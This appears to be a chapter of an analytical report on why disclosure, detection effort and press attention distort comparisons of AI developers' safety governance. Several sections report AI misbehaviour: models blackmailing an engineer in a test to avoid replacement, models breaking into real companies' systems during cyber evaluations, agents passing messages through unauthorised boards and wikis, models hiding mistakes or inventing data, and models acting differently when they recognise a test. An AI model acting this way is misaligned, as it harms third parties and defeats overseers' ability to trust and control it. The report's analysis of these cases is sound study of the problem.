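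The transparency index clearly shows that cooperating with graders can raise a company's grade for disclosure. Its first edition, in 2023, relied on already public information. In 2024 the researchers asked companies to submit reports, and companies revealed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. For three developers, new disclosures accounted for roughly half of their points. In the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues again found that companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. The researchers had to gather the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic, whose score shows that a company can outrank most of its peers without filing a report.

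### Evidence from company ratings

Investors have faced a similar problem for much longer. Rating agencies grade thousands of companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance, and much of their evidence comes from what the companies publish about themselves.

Kotsantonis and Serafeim (2019), in *Four Things No One Will Tell You About ESG Data*, looked at why ESG ratings are hard to compare. In a sample of 50 large companies, they found more than 20 ways of reporting employee health and safety data. When a company reports nothing, raters fill the gap by different methods, which Kotsantonis and Serafeim found can produce large discrepancies between the raters' scores.

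Suppose two developers each have 6 of the 10 controls that a grader looks for. The first truthfully discloses whether it has each one and gets 60%. The second discloses this for only five controls, four of which it has. The second developer gets 40% if the grader counts undisclosed controls as absent, 80% if the grader leaves them out, and 70% if the grader assumes that it has them at the first developer's rate of 60%. None of the three methods gives the developers equal grades, and the last two reward the second developer for disclosing selectively.

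Company size also complicates the comparison. Drempetic, Klein and Zwergel (2020), in *The Influence of Firm Size on the ESG Score*, analysed Thomson Reuters ratings and found higher scores for larger firms, firms with more resources for supplying data, and firms with more data available. Larger firms may behave better, so this doesn't prove that supplying more data is enough to raise a score. But it does mean that a rating can partly measure a company's capacity to answer questions. An AI developer with a large policy department can complete a long survey far more easily than a small developer can.

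In *Why Is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of the Beholder?*, Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi (2022) found that the major ESG raters disagreed more about companies that disclosed more. Raters also disagreed more about outcomes than about policies, and disclosure seemed to widen the disagreement about outcomes in particular. This is probably because raters still have to interpret each new figure, and they have no agreed standard for what counts as good.

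If AI governance works the same way, fuller disclosure will increase disagreement among graders before it leads to consensus. Outsiders can't test this on the safety index, because the institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential and publishes only the averages. It could publish the spread of grades for each company without naming the reviewers.

### Should a grade reward disclosure?

Supporters of rewarding disclosure can argue that it is part of good governance as well as evidence of it. Employees, regulators and customers can hold a company to a halt procedure only if they know it exists. The institute makes a similar case for publishing whistleblowing policies, because a company can hide restrictive terms in a private policy, and publishing it exposes the company to scrutiny by journalists and prospective staff.

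Rewarding disclosure also changes companies' incentives. When readers give silent companies the benefit of the doubt, those companies have little reason to disclose. A grader who gives them a zero restores that reason. The 2024 transparency reports suggest that companies respond to this kind of pressure. Anthropic's whistleblowing policy may be another case. In 2025 the institute gave the company zero for the policy's accessibility, and Anthropic said in its survey response that it planned to share more. By the next edition it had published a policy for reporting breaches of its safety framework and scored 10. New state laws on whistleblowing were also adding pressure, so the change can't be credited to the index alone.

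The incentive has limits. The average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. The researchers had rewritten many of the indicators, so the two averages are hard to compare, but some companies did withdraw information. In 2025, AI21 Labs, one of the three highest scorers, no longer disclosed the computing power and energy used in training, as it had in 2024. The five scored members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one.

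The main objection is that grades begin to measure documents instead of practice. Meta's whistleblowing policy scored 4.7 in 2026, not far behind the leaders. Meanwhile, Meta was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement that barred its former policy director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from criticising the company, with a penalty of $50,000 per breach. The institute's reviewers marked Meta down for this conflict, but they could do so only because the dispute had become public. When a company has good documents and its disputes stay private, graders can judge it only by the documents.

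Rewarding disclosure can also lead companies to focus on whatever the grader checks. Writing a policy takes less effort than giving a safety committee real independence, and answering a survey takes even less. On most of the 29 whistleblowing points, a company can improve its score by adding a paragraph.

Much of the disagreement comes from using one grade both to influence companies and to describe them. There is good reason to penalise silence in an index meant to change companies' behaviour, and the penalty works best if companies know about it in advance. That reason doesn't apply to a map meant to describe who can stop a release, where a zero for an unpublished power is a factual claim that the evidence may not support. The Future of Life Institute intends its index both to strengthen incentives and to inform readers about safety practices, so its grades have to serve both purposes.

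### Separating disclosure from practice

The simplest correction is to publish two scores, one for how much a company discloses and one for what the evidence shows about its practices. The practice score should treat unknown items as unknown, which usually means reporting a range. Readers can then see whether a company's low standing comes from evidence of poor practices or from a lack of evidence.

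Direct credit for openness doesn't explain the 2026 ranking. A rough calculation that removes the information-sharing domain leaves the order unchanged, except that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are too close to separate. Anthropic's overall score of 2.66 means that its six domain scores add up to 15.96. Its B+ for information sharing corresponds to a score between 3.3 and 3.7, so its other five domains average about 2.5. The same calculation gives OpenAI about 2.2, Google DeepMind 1.8, Meta 1.3, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud 0.8 each, xAI 0.55, DeepSeek 0.4 and Mistral 0.2.

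Dropping this domain removes only the direct credit for disclosure. The other five domains still depend on what companies chose to reveal, and some still contain zeros for missing information. Dropping it also removes scores for things other than disclosure, such as a company's lobbying on safety laws, which the institute files under the same heading.

Another correction is to compare companies only on items known for all of them, such as legal structure, which incorporation records and official announcements cover. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, companies whose charters commit them to a public purpose as well as to profit, and each has a separate body with power over its board. The institute lists the other seven as ordinary for-profit companies or parts of them. Public records show that xAI had benefit status until it quietly gave it up in May 2024. A survey reply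 might have missed this change, since xAI went on describing itself in court as a benefit corporation for months afterwards.

Comparing companies only on items they all disclose leaves little to compare. If nine companies each disclosed a random 70% of 37 items, only one or two items would be known for all nine. Real disclosures overlap more than that, because companies tend to publish the same kinds of document, but the most secretive company still limits what all nine can be compared on. The shared items also tend to be formal ones, such as charters and signed commitments, which reveal least about daily practice. Comparing two companies at a time keeps more items, about 18 per pair under the same assumption. But each comparison then rests on different evidence, so the results may not combine into a single ranking.

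Analysts can also recalculate grades without the survey evidence. For Meta's whistleblowing policy, the 2025 score of 2.2 is a crude substitute, since Meta hadn't replied to the survey that year. Using it instead of the later 4.7 keeps Meta behind the three leaders and ahead of the other five developers, but more than doubles its gap to the leaders. If Meta improved its policy between the two editions, this substitution overstates how much the survey response raised its score.

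The institute already highlights survey answers in the sheets it gives reviewers, so it could ask each reviewer to grade a company first without those answers and then with them. Because the indicators, date and reviewers would be the same, the difference between the grades would measure the effect of the answers for that company and panel. Publishing both grades would also show readers which results depend on a company's unverified description of itself.

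A grade that excludes survey answers isn't necessarily more accurate, because some answers are true and appear nowhere else. Ignoring them penalizes a company that would rather answer a questionnaire than publish a policy. It also still treats companies unequally, because OpenAI's published whistleblowing policy would count but the details Google gave only in its survey reply would not.

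## Comparing fault records when some developers look harder and report more

Counting the faults that each developer reports may seem a more direct comparison than grading its documents. A fault can be dangerous behaviour by a model or a failure in the safeguards around it. For faults that a developer finds and reports itself,

reported faults = actual faults × share detected × share disclosed

In the earlier formula for *s*, *r* is the share detected and *p* is the share disclosed. The formula leaves out *a* because it assumes that the analyst reads every report.

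Suppose developer A has 20 faults, detects 60% of them and discloses 80% of those it detects. On average it reports 9.6 faults, or 48% of its total. Developer B has 60 faults, detects 20% and discloses 10% of those, so it reports an average of 1.2, or 2% of its total. A looks eight times worse than B, although it has only a third as many faults, because it reports 24 times as large a share of its faults.

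A developer can also seem to get worse while it improves. If A cuts its faults from 20 to 15 and raises its detection from 60% to 90%, its reports rise from 9.6 to 10.8.

Analysts rarely know what share of its faults each developer finds and reports. But because B's list is an eighth as long as A's, they can tell that B has fewer faults only if its share is more than an eighth of A's. If A's share is 48%, B's must be more than 6%. An analyst who knows that B barely monitors its tests, or has never published an embarrassing result, has reason to doubt that B's share is that high.

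Outsiders also find faults, which narrows the gap. If they independently find and publish 5% of every developer's faults, the expected totals become 10.1 for A and 4.1 for B. The ranking is still reversed, with A looking about two and a half times worse than B.

### The blackmail finding of May 2025

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its 120-page system card described a test in which the model worked at a fictional company with access to its email. The model learned that a newer system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The testers had designed the scenario to force a choice between accepting replacement and using manipulation, and the model frequently threatened to expose the affair. Headlines said the model "will scheme" and had "resorted to blackmail" (Goldman 2025, *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*).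 Some people on social media said the results made users distrust both the model and Anthropic.

At that point, the public record contained one blackmailing model. The next month, Anthropic published the results of a similar scenario for 16 models from several developers, with 100 runs per model. The table shows ten of the models.

| Model | Developer | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
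| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 15% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | Anthropic | 10% |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 0% |

Blackmail was common, and it varied more between two models from the same company than between the most blackmail-prone models of different companies. Readers in May could have thought it was peculiar to Claude only because nobody had published the same test on other models.

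Anthropic had an interest in this result, since it made the company's own model look less unusual. But the design may have worked against Anthropic, because its researchers first developed the scenario with an earlier Claude model and adjusted it to close off harmless options. They released their code so others could check the findings. The rates depend on the prompt's wording, and a small addition raised Llama 4 Maverick's rate from 0% to 12%.

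Some people who follow AI safety complained that the press had punished Anthropic for being the only company to publish such research openly. Anthropic was not entirely alone, since OpenAI had just opened a public site for its own safety test results, as Goldman noted. Critics also replied, about a different finding in the system card, that the model's occasional reporting of users' wrongdoing to the authorities was a feature Anthropic wanted. They thought it fair to single out a company for something it advertises, even if rival products do the same. Defenders answered that the system card had described such behaviour as a concerning extreme. Either way, the critics' argument doesn't extend to blackmail, which nobody presented as a feature. Another suggestion was that Anthropic could have tested several companies' models from the start, though a system card reports on one developer's own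 models.

It is less clear whether the backlash made other companies more secretive. Goldman thought this likely, and pointed out that OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card and that Google had published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks late. But both happened in March and April, before the headlines, so they show only that disclosure was already uneven. Anthropic responded to the coverage by publishing more. If bad publicity does deter companies, it will mostly reduce *p* for the most alarming findings, which are the most important ones to map.

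### Who disclosed what in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face made the intrusion public on 16 July. It said that an autonomous AI agent was responsible but that it didn't know which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and its investigators made the connection to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

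Some of OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs much earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first to late May, when an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The security team opened an incident on 5 July, but the leaders who handled it didn't know about the message board or what it meant, and evaluations then resumed.

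It is hard to say when OpenAI "detected" this fault. Choosing a date in May would credit the company with monitoring that changed nothing, and choosing one in July would ignore what the first team saw. For a map of who can stop what, it is more useful to know that one team's feedback did not reach the people who needed it. Outsiders know this because OpenAI published it on 26 August. Maps of other companies may show no similar failure only because those companies haven't published a similar account.

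OpenAI's announcement in July prompted Anthropic to check its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began on 23 July and reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. A testing environment run by Irregular, an outside evaluation company, had been open to the internet by mistake. Anthropic published the cases on 30 July and urged other developers to carry out similar reviews. The two affected organisations it had reached had not noticed anything.

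In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator that was to investigate the incidents, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed. The set contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to cybersecurity, and found no other incidents as severe.

Irregular had also tested models for OpenAI, Meta and Google, which had similar incidents. Anthropic told Irregular about its cases on 27 July, and Irregular says it notified all the relevant companies in late July, so Anthropic's search may have brought the others' cases to light.

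| Developer | Date the Irregular case became public | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | The company published the results of its own search |
| OpenAI | By 5 August | The company described it in a post on outside evaluations |
| Meta | 5 August | The company confirmed it after a press report |
| Google | 18 September | The company confirmed it after a press report |

The news site The Information reported Meta's case earlier on the same day that Meta confirmed it, according to Security Affairs' *Meta AI Model Hacked a Company During Testing*. Sabin (2026) reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google acknowledged its three incidents, which dated from May, only after an article in the *Wall Street Journal*.

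This episode is close to an experiment in which detection is equal and only disclosure differs. According to Irregular, all four companies knew about their cases by the end of July. Yet for more than six weeks after 5 August, a count of public incidents would have shown cases at three of them and none at Google. According to Willison (2026), a software developer who keeps a running list of such accidents, Google said it hadn't thought public disclosure was warranted, because its model did no harm and stopped each time it recognised a real company. Anthropic did disclose a comparable case, as one of the three incidents it published in July also ended when the model recognised that its target was real.

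Publishing faults drew official scrutiny. Two days after Meta's confirmation, a US senator wrote to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, questioning the company's safeguards and asking who authorises weaker ones during tests (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026). Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. Google faced no such questions about its own cases during those weeks.

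Willison's list, which runs to October, includes no incidents at xAI, Mistral or any Chinese developer, but this doesn't show that none occurred.

OpenAI's record kept growing, partly because outsiders were looking for its agents. In September, independent researchers reported that OpenAI agents had used public wikis to exchange messages and had attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its own sites and found more activity. It said the search focused on OpenAI's agents. A company already known for one kind of fault can therefore attract a more thorough search than its rivals, so the 5% in the earlier example would be higher for that company than for the others.

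*Not solved* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 16 September OpenAI itself disclosed six further cases, in which models had hidden mistakes or made up data, and set out how it would report such incidents in future. Anthropic has also announced a regular reporting process, with criteria for what to publish. If both companies follow through, the number of faults they report will probably rise in 2027 even if their models behave no worse.

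### Blood clots, hospital errors and human rights

Measures of hospital quality have the same problem. One such measure is the rate of dangerous blood clots in the legs or lungs after major surgery, but doctors find many of these clots only if they order a scan. *Evaluation of Surveillance Bias and the Validity of the Venous Thromboembolism Quality Measure* (Bilimoria et al., 2013) examined Medicare claims for 954,926 surgical discharges from 2,786 American hospitals and divided the hospitals into four groups by how often they scanned for clots.

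The hospitals that scanned least performed 32 scans per 1,000 patients and recorded 5.0 clots per 1,000, after adjustment for patients' risks. The hospitals that scanned most performed 167 scans per 1,000 and recorded 13.5 clots. Hospitals that scored better on general measures of quality gave preventive treatment slightly more often, yet they recorded more clots (6.4 per 1,000, against 4.8 in the lowest-scoring group).

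The study didn't assign hospitals to scan more or less, so part of the difference may exist because symptoms of real clots led doctors to order scans. But it is hard to explain why better-equipped hospitals that gave more preventive treatment would cause more clots, so more searching is the likelier explanation. A patient choosing a hospital by its clot rate could easily end up avoiding the more careful one.

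Disclosure by AI developers resembles incident reporting in English hospitals, where staff decide whether to report errors and near misses to a national system. Hutchinson and colleagues (2009) found in *Trends in healthcare incident reporting and relationship to safety and quality data in acute hospitals* that hospitals with higher reporting rates also scored better on independent measures of safety culture. Reporting rates also rose the longer a hospital had been connected to the system, probably because staff got used to reporting rather than because hospitals became more dangerous.

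In human-rights monitoring, the standard itself can also change. Scholars score governments by reading the annual reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department, and for decades the average scores showed little improvement. Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time*, argued that the monitors had become stricter by looking harder for abuse, looking in more places and classifying more acts as abuse. A government that behaved the same in 2010 as in 1980 would therefore get a worse report.

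AI developers' reports could easily follow the same pattern. Before 2026, few people would have expected a developer to publish a case in which a model made up data during an internal task. OpenAI now publishes such cases. An analyst who compares its fault counts for 2025 and 2027 will partly be measuring this change in reporting.

### Giving every developer the same test

The most direct correction is for one tester to run an identical test on every developer's models and publish all the results, which makes detection effort and disclosure equal. Blackmail had looked like a fault of one model until Anthropic's 16-model study tested for it this way and found that the tendency was widespread.

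Even a test applied to every developer's models detects only the faults it was designed to detect. Anthropic had tested its models extensively before release, but it says those tests gave no warning of misbehaviour as serious as the incidents found in July. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In the blackmail study, a Claude model misbehaved less when it stated that the situation was a test than when it stated that the situation was real. Outside testers can usually test only publicly available models, but the model that mainly drove the Hugging Face intrusion was used only inside OpenAI.

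Model tests also give only indirect evidence about governance. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o both came from OpenAI, but their rates were 80% and 15%. The scores don't show who at OpenAI reviewed either model, or whether that person could have delayed its release.

### Dividing faults by the amount of searching

Without a common test, an analyst might divide the number of faults each developer reported by how much it searched. This requires developers to publish the size of their searches. Anthropic did, but the statements by Meta and Google that reached the press did not give this figure.

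Incident rates can be very unstable, as Anthropic's own numbers show. Its first search found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about 2 per 100,000. After a larger scan, the total was four incidents in 481 million transcripts, or less than 1 per 100 million. The rate fell by a factor of about 2,500, mostly because the second search covered a lot of material where such incidents were unlikely.

Willison quotes the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, as finding 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet, mostly by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, in 122 attempts at two cybersecurity challenges. That is 16% of attempts, compared with 0.004% of the runs in Anthropic's first search. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access, and it counted any unsanctioned action, including failed attempts, while Anthropic counted only cases in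 which a model got into somebody's system. Because of these differences, the more than 3,000-fold gap between the two rates is almost no evidence of which organisation ran safer tests.

Dividing by the amount of searching can reverse a ranking, as it does in the hospital data. The hospitals that scanned most had nearly three times as many clots per patient as those that scanned least. But a rough calculation gives them about 8 clots per 100 scans, compared with 16 at the hospitals that scanned least. One would expect this if doctors who order few scans reserve them for the patients who worry them most. Likewise, a developer that reviews only its most suspicious transcripts will find more faults per transcript reviewed than one that reviews everything.

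Random sampling avoids this problem. Fault rates would be comparable if each developer reviewed 10,000 randomly chosen runs of the same kind of test, using the same method and definition of a fault. But serious faults may be too rare for random sampling to find reliably. At Anthropic's rate of six affected runs in 141,006, a sample of 10,000 would contain no affected runs about two-thirds of the time.

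How well a search works also matters, and a developer can test this by checking whether the search finds known faults. Anthropic's larger scan found all four known incidents again. That is encouraging, but a scan that catches only half of such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic designed this scan after studying them. When the company tried a newer set of monitors on the same incidents, the monitors caught three but missed the one involving Mythos 5, which the company considers the most worrying.

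### Counting only what nobody can hide

Another approach is to compare only faults so serious that they would become public whatever the developer did. If every developer detects and discloses nearly all of these faults, the reported numbers are close to the true ones. Similarly, hospital researchers often prefer to count deaths rather than reported errors, because a death is harder for a hospital to overlook than a near miss.

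The events of 2026 suggest that even break-ins at other companies can stay hidden. The two victims that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, and Google's three cases from May did not become public until September. A cut-off that excluded hidden cases would have to be much higher, perhaps at incidents that disrupt a public service for days.

So few incidents would then remain that chance would dominate the comparison. Suppose one developer has three incidents and another has one. Even if both had the same underlying risk, four incidents would split 3–1 or 4–0 more than 60% of the time. Rare disasters also may not reflect how well a company handles everyday faults.

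Developers also judge the severity of their own incidents, and they may revise those judgments. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, because the models seemed to believe that everything they reached was part of a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and it called their behaviour misaligned and reckless. An analyst who counted only alignment failures would have recorded none in July and at least three in September for the same events. In October, Anthropic described further activity by its agents, which according to the *New York Times* included 20 incomplete visa applications on a US government website. Whether an analyst counts those applications depends on the threshold they set for a fault.

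### Estimating the reporting standard

Fariss tried to separate governments' conduct from the strictness of the people judging them. His statistical model treats each country's true respect for human rights in a given year as an unknown quantity that influences several published indicators. Some indicators come from the annual reports, and the model allows their standard to change from year to year. Others record extreme events such as genocides and mass killings. Researchers revise those records as evidence emerges, so he assumed that their standard stayed constant and used them as a baseline. If reports of torture increase while mass killings decline, the model can attribute part of the increase to stricter monitoring. With this adjustment, he found that respect for human rights had improved.

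The anchor is necessary because the number of reported faults depends on both how many faults there are and what proportion the developer finds and reports. If a developer's reports stay the same for two years, its faults may have halved while the proportion it found and reported doubled. The simplest anchor for AI developers would compare minor faults with severe ones. Suppose two developers each report three severe faults, but one reports 60 minor faults and the other 6. If both really have 30 minor faults for every severe one, and neither can hide the severe ones, the first reports 67% of its minor faults and the second 7%.

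The conclusion depends on that "if", and the second developer may simply have fewer minor faults. Cingranelli and Filippov (2018), in *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?*, made a similar objection to Fariss. When they replaced all his data on lesser abuses with random numbers, his model produced the same improving trend, so the trend came from the records of mass killing. When they relaxed his assumptions so that every indicator could count similarly, the improvement disappeared. Fariss had data on most of the world's countries over six decades. With fewer than a dozen frontier developers and hardly two years of comparable incident reports, a model of this kind would mostly reflect the analyst's assumptions. It would still be useful for making those assumptions explicit, so that others can change them.

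### Many reports don't prove good governance

Careful developers report more faults, but a developer can report more simply because it has more, so it would also be a mistake to treat a long list as a good sign. Suppose developer C has 200 faults, detects 30% of them and discloses half of those. It reports 30, three times as many as A, so a reader who rewards reporting would rank it first, even though it has ten times as many faults as A.

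The evidence from English hospitals is weaker on this point than people sometimes suggest. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell et al., 2015) analysed 5.9 million incident reports from a decade. Hospitals with higher reporting rates faced fewer legal claims, but the paper found no significant association between reporting rates and either deaths or patient satisfaction. Reporting rates tended to be higher where staff were more confident that reports would stay confidential and lead to feedback, though the correlations were weak (0.17 to 0.26). The paper advised against using reporting rates to judge how safe a hospital is. About 70% of the reported incidents had caused no harm, so a hospital could add many reports without reporting anything serious.

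OpenAI has one of the longest public lists of incidents of any developer, but the list is mixed evidence about the company. OpenAI missed warnings and later published a detailed account of missing them, while outsiders were the first to report some of the other cases. A map should record who found each fault. If victims, journalists and outside researchers keep finding a company's faults before the company reports them, its own detection or disclosure is probably poor, however long its list is.

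A developer's decisions after a fault are also better evidence of control than its number of faults. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it first found suspicious transcripts. OpenAI's on-call staff looked at an alert on 27 June and let the evaluation continue. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because Anthropic's staff had just read about what happened at Hugging Face, and OpenAI's staff had no such example in June. But a map of who can stop a test should include both decisions, which a count of incidents would leave out.

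## Correcting for the attention paid to crises

A decision to stop something is much more likely to become public than a decision to go ahead. When a company dismisses an executive or cancels a launch, somebody usually loses and has a reason to talk. People rarely feel aggrieved when a manager approves something, lets a model skip a test or miss a target, or makes a small procedural change, such as requiring two reviewers to sign off instead of three. The only trace of these decisions may be a ticket that nobody outside the company knows to ask for.

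Journalists widen the gap in attention between crises and routine decisions. *How Events Enter the Public Sphere* (Oliver and Myers, 1999) lists conflict, human drama and the unusual among the standards that journalism students learn for judging what is news. An approval that follows the rules has none of these.

In the example of 400 release decisions, this kind of selection raised the apparent share of holds from 10% to 53%. The distortion grows if approvals are even harder to see. Suppose a developer makes 50 release decisions, stopping 5 releases (again 10%) and approving 45. If half the stops but only 2% of the approvals become public, outsiders would see, on average, 2.5 stops and 0.9 approvals, so about 74% of the visible decisions would be stops.

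The visible decisions can also mislead readers about who makes most decisions. Suppose the chief executive personally settled four of the five stops, because people were fighting over them, but only five of the 45 approvals, and a deployment manager handled everything else. The chief executive would have made 18% of all decisions but about 62% of the visible ones. A map drawn from crises would show who wins open conflicts but miss that the deployment manager makes most routine approvals.

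Outsiders don't know what share of stops or approvals becomes public, so they can't weight the visible cases to correct the distortion. An analyst who knew both rates could count each visible stop twice and each visible approval 50 times, but the result would still be erratic. About 40% of the time, none of the 45 approvals would be public, and the analyst would estimate that there had been none.

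### Three decisions that made the news

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board announced that it had removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, because he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire them. Five days later Altman was back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him were leaving the board. The episode showed that staff and investors acting together could overcome the board's legal power to dismiss its chief executive, but it did not show who was approving changes to ChatGPT that month or whether the board ever saw such decisions.

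On 28 September, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter broke the news that OpenAI had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it planned to launch in October (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model had regressed. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission.

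Researchers had raised these concerns in internal tests, and the company acted on them. This is good evidence that objections can succeed at OpenAI, but weaker evidence about who can stop a release. Jain explained the decision but may not have made it. The leadership accepted the objection, so the case doesn't show what would have happened if they had disagreed. Knowing about related routine decisions would help, especially any in which an earlier model did slightly worse on the same tests and was released anyway, but readers can't count such cases from the news.

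Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the third decision himself in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026. He said that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. The announcement shows that Anthropic will hold back a major training run when its chief executive wants to, but it doesn't show whether anyone could impose a delay that he opposed. Smaller-scale research continued during the delay, and outsiders can't tell from the announcement who approves those experiments or how often anyone rejects one.

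Companies publish some of these decisions because they reflect well on the company, and others because the news may come out anyway. Gibilisco and Steinberg's *Strategic Reporting* mathematically models a similar choice, in which a government decides whether to admit to harming civilians while independent organisations may investigate. A developer whose researchers might talk to a newspaper about a shelved model is in a comparable position. It has little to gain from publishing a routine approval and little to fear if others reveal it.

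### Which events the press covers

To measure how strongly the press favours conflict, researchers need a list of events that doesn't come from the press, such as police records of demonstrations. *Images of protest* (McCarthy, McPhail and Smith, 1996) compared these records for Washington, D.C., in 1982 and 1991 with coverage in two newspapers and on three television networks. The media covered only a small fraction of the demonstrations. The strongest predictors of coverage were a demonstration's size and whether its issue was already getting media attention.

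*Selektionskriterien in der Berichterstattung von Fernsehen und Zeitungen*, a German article on the same city and years, reports 1,209 officially approved demonstrations in 1982 and 1,856 in 1991. More than half had fewer than 25 participants, and most got no coverage. Demonstrations were more likely to be covered if violence occurred or seemed likely.

Zeff presented the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra as a follow-up to a summer of reports about AI systems going rogue. Editors would probably have covered the cancellation of a major OpenAI model in any year, but a smaller hold over the same kind of misbehaviour had a better chance of coverage in September 2026 than a year earlier. This complicates comparisons of AI companies over time, because a rise in reports of such holds could mean that companies have grown more cautious or that editors have grown more interested.

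Oliver and Myers used a broader list of 382 public events from one year of police records in Madison, Wisconsin, including street parties and concerts as well as protests. Local newspapers covered 32% of the events overall. They covered 52% of those that involved social or political conflict and 28% of those that didn't. Conflict generally made coverage more likely even among events of similar size and form.

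These rates are much less lopsided than the ones in the invented case. If 52% of the stops and 28% of the approvals became public, stops would make up 17% of the visible decisions, which is not far from the true 10%. The figure of 74% therefore depends on assuming that approvals at AI companies are far harder to see than concerts in Madison. That seems likely, since reporters can observe a concert but not a review meeting, but the true rates could lie anywhere between these and the invented ones.

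Routine events can also attract coverage when reporters know about them in advance. The Madison papers covered 63% of annual events and 27% of the others. The technology press likewise covers nearly every major model release, but it reports on the product and seldom on who approved it or whether anyone objected. Drama doesn't guarantee coverage. Myers and Caniglia (2004), in *All the Rioting That's Fit to Print*, found that the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* together covered fewer than half of the American civil disorders of 1968 and 1969 that newspapers across the country recorded.

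Selective reporting can even make one thing look like the cause of another. Weidmann (2016), in *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data*, asked whether mobile phone coverage leads to more insurgent violence. Weidmann had a military dataset of almost all insurgent attacks in Afghanistan and checked which had appeared in the international news. Attacks in places with phone coverage were more likely to be reported. Phone coverage therefore seemed to increase violence in the news data, but the effect disappeared in the military data.

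Governance maps can go wrong in the same way. Suppose staff talk more freely to reporters at companies that give safety staff a formal right to object. The news would cover more disputes at those companies, and a reader might conclude that the right to object causes disputes, even though other companies have just as many in private.

Weidmann also proposed a test for this problem. An attack that kills 20 people will make the news with or without phone coverage, so if the apparent effect of phones on violence shrinks as attacks get more severe, selective reporting probably explains part of it. A published finding from Africa showed that pattern. An analyst could apply the test to AI companies by checking whether a difference between two of them in disputes over minor features persists in disputes over flagship models. With so few companies and public disputes, the answer would rarely be clear.

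Even when a conflict reaches the press, the coverage may contain little about procedure. *From Protest to Agenda-Building* (Smith, McCarthy and colleagues, 2001) examined 635 reports of Washington demonstrations. When there were arrests, violence or counter-demonstrators, the reports concentrated on the event and gave less space to the issue behind it. Accounts of Altman's removal similarly covered those five days almost hour by hour, but contained much less about how OpenAI normally approved a model.

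Researchers disagree about how much harm such selection does. Earl, Martin and colleagues (2004), in *The Use of Newspaper Data in the Study of Collective Action*, were fairly optimistic. They found that newspapers tend to get the basic facts right, and that selection was consistent over time in several studies. They also pointed out that even 5% of events would be enough if they were representative, which Meng's formula also implies. Ortiz, Myers and colleagues (2005), in *Where Do We Stand with Newspaper Data?*, read the same literature and concluded that newspaper data often fall short of acceptable standards. They argued that the bias varies between outlets, places and periods, so a statistical correction could make the results worse.

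Later evidence supports the pessimists, at least for armed conflict. *News Media Reporting Patterns and our Biased Understanding of Global Unrest* (Shaver, 2022) compared press-based datasets with administrative records from five countries and found systematic gaps. In a large replication exercise, the press-based data failed to reproduce results published in leading journals. The pessimists' view also fits AI companies better, because press interest in them can change within one summer and there is no equivalent of a police log for estimating a correction. Ortiz and colleagues add that researchers make a second selection when they choose which press reports to use. A mapmaker who searches news archives for resignations and scandals also makes this second selection.

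### When a crisis opens the routine record

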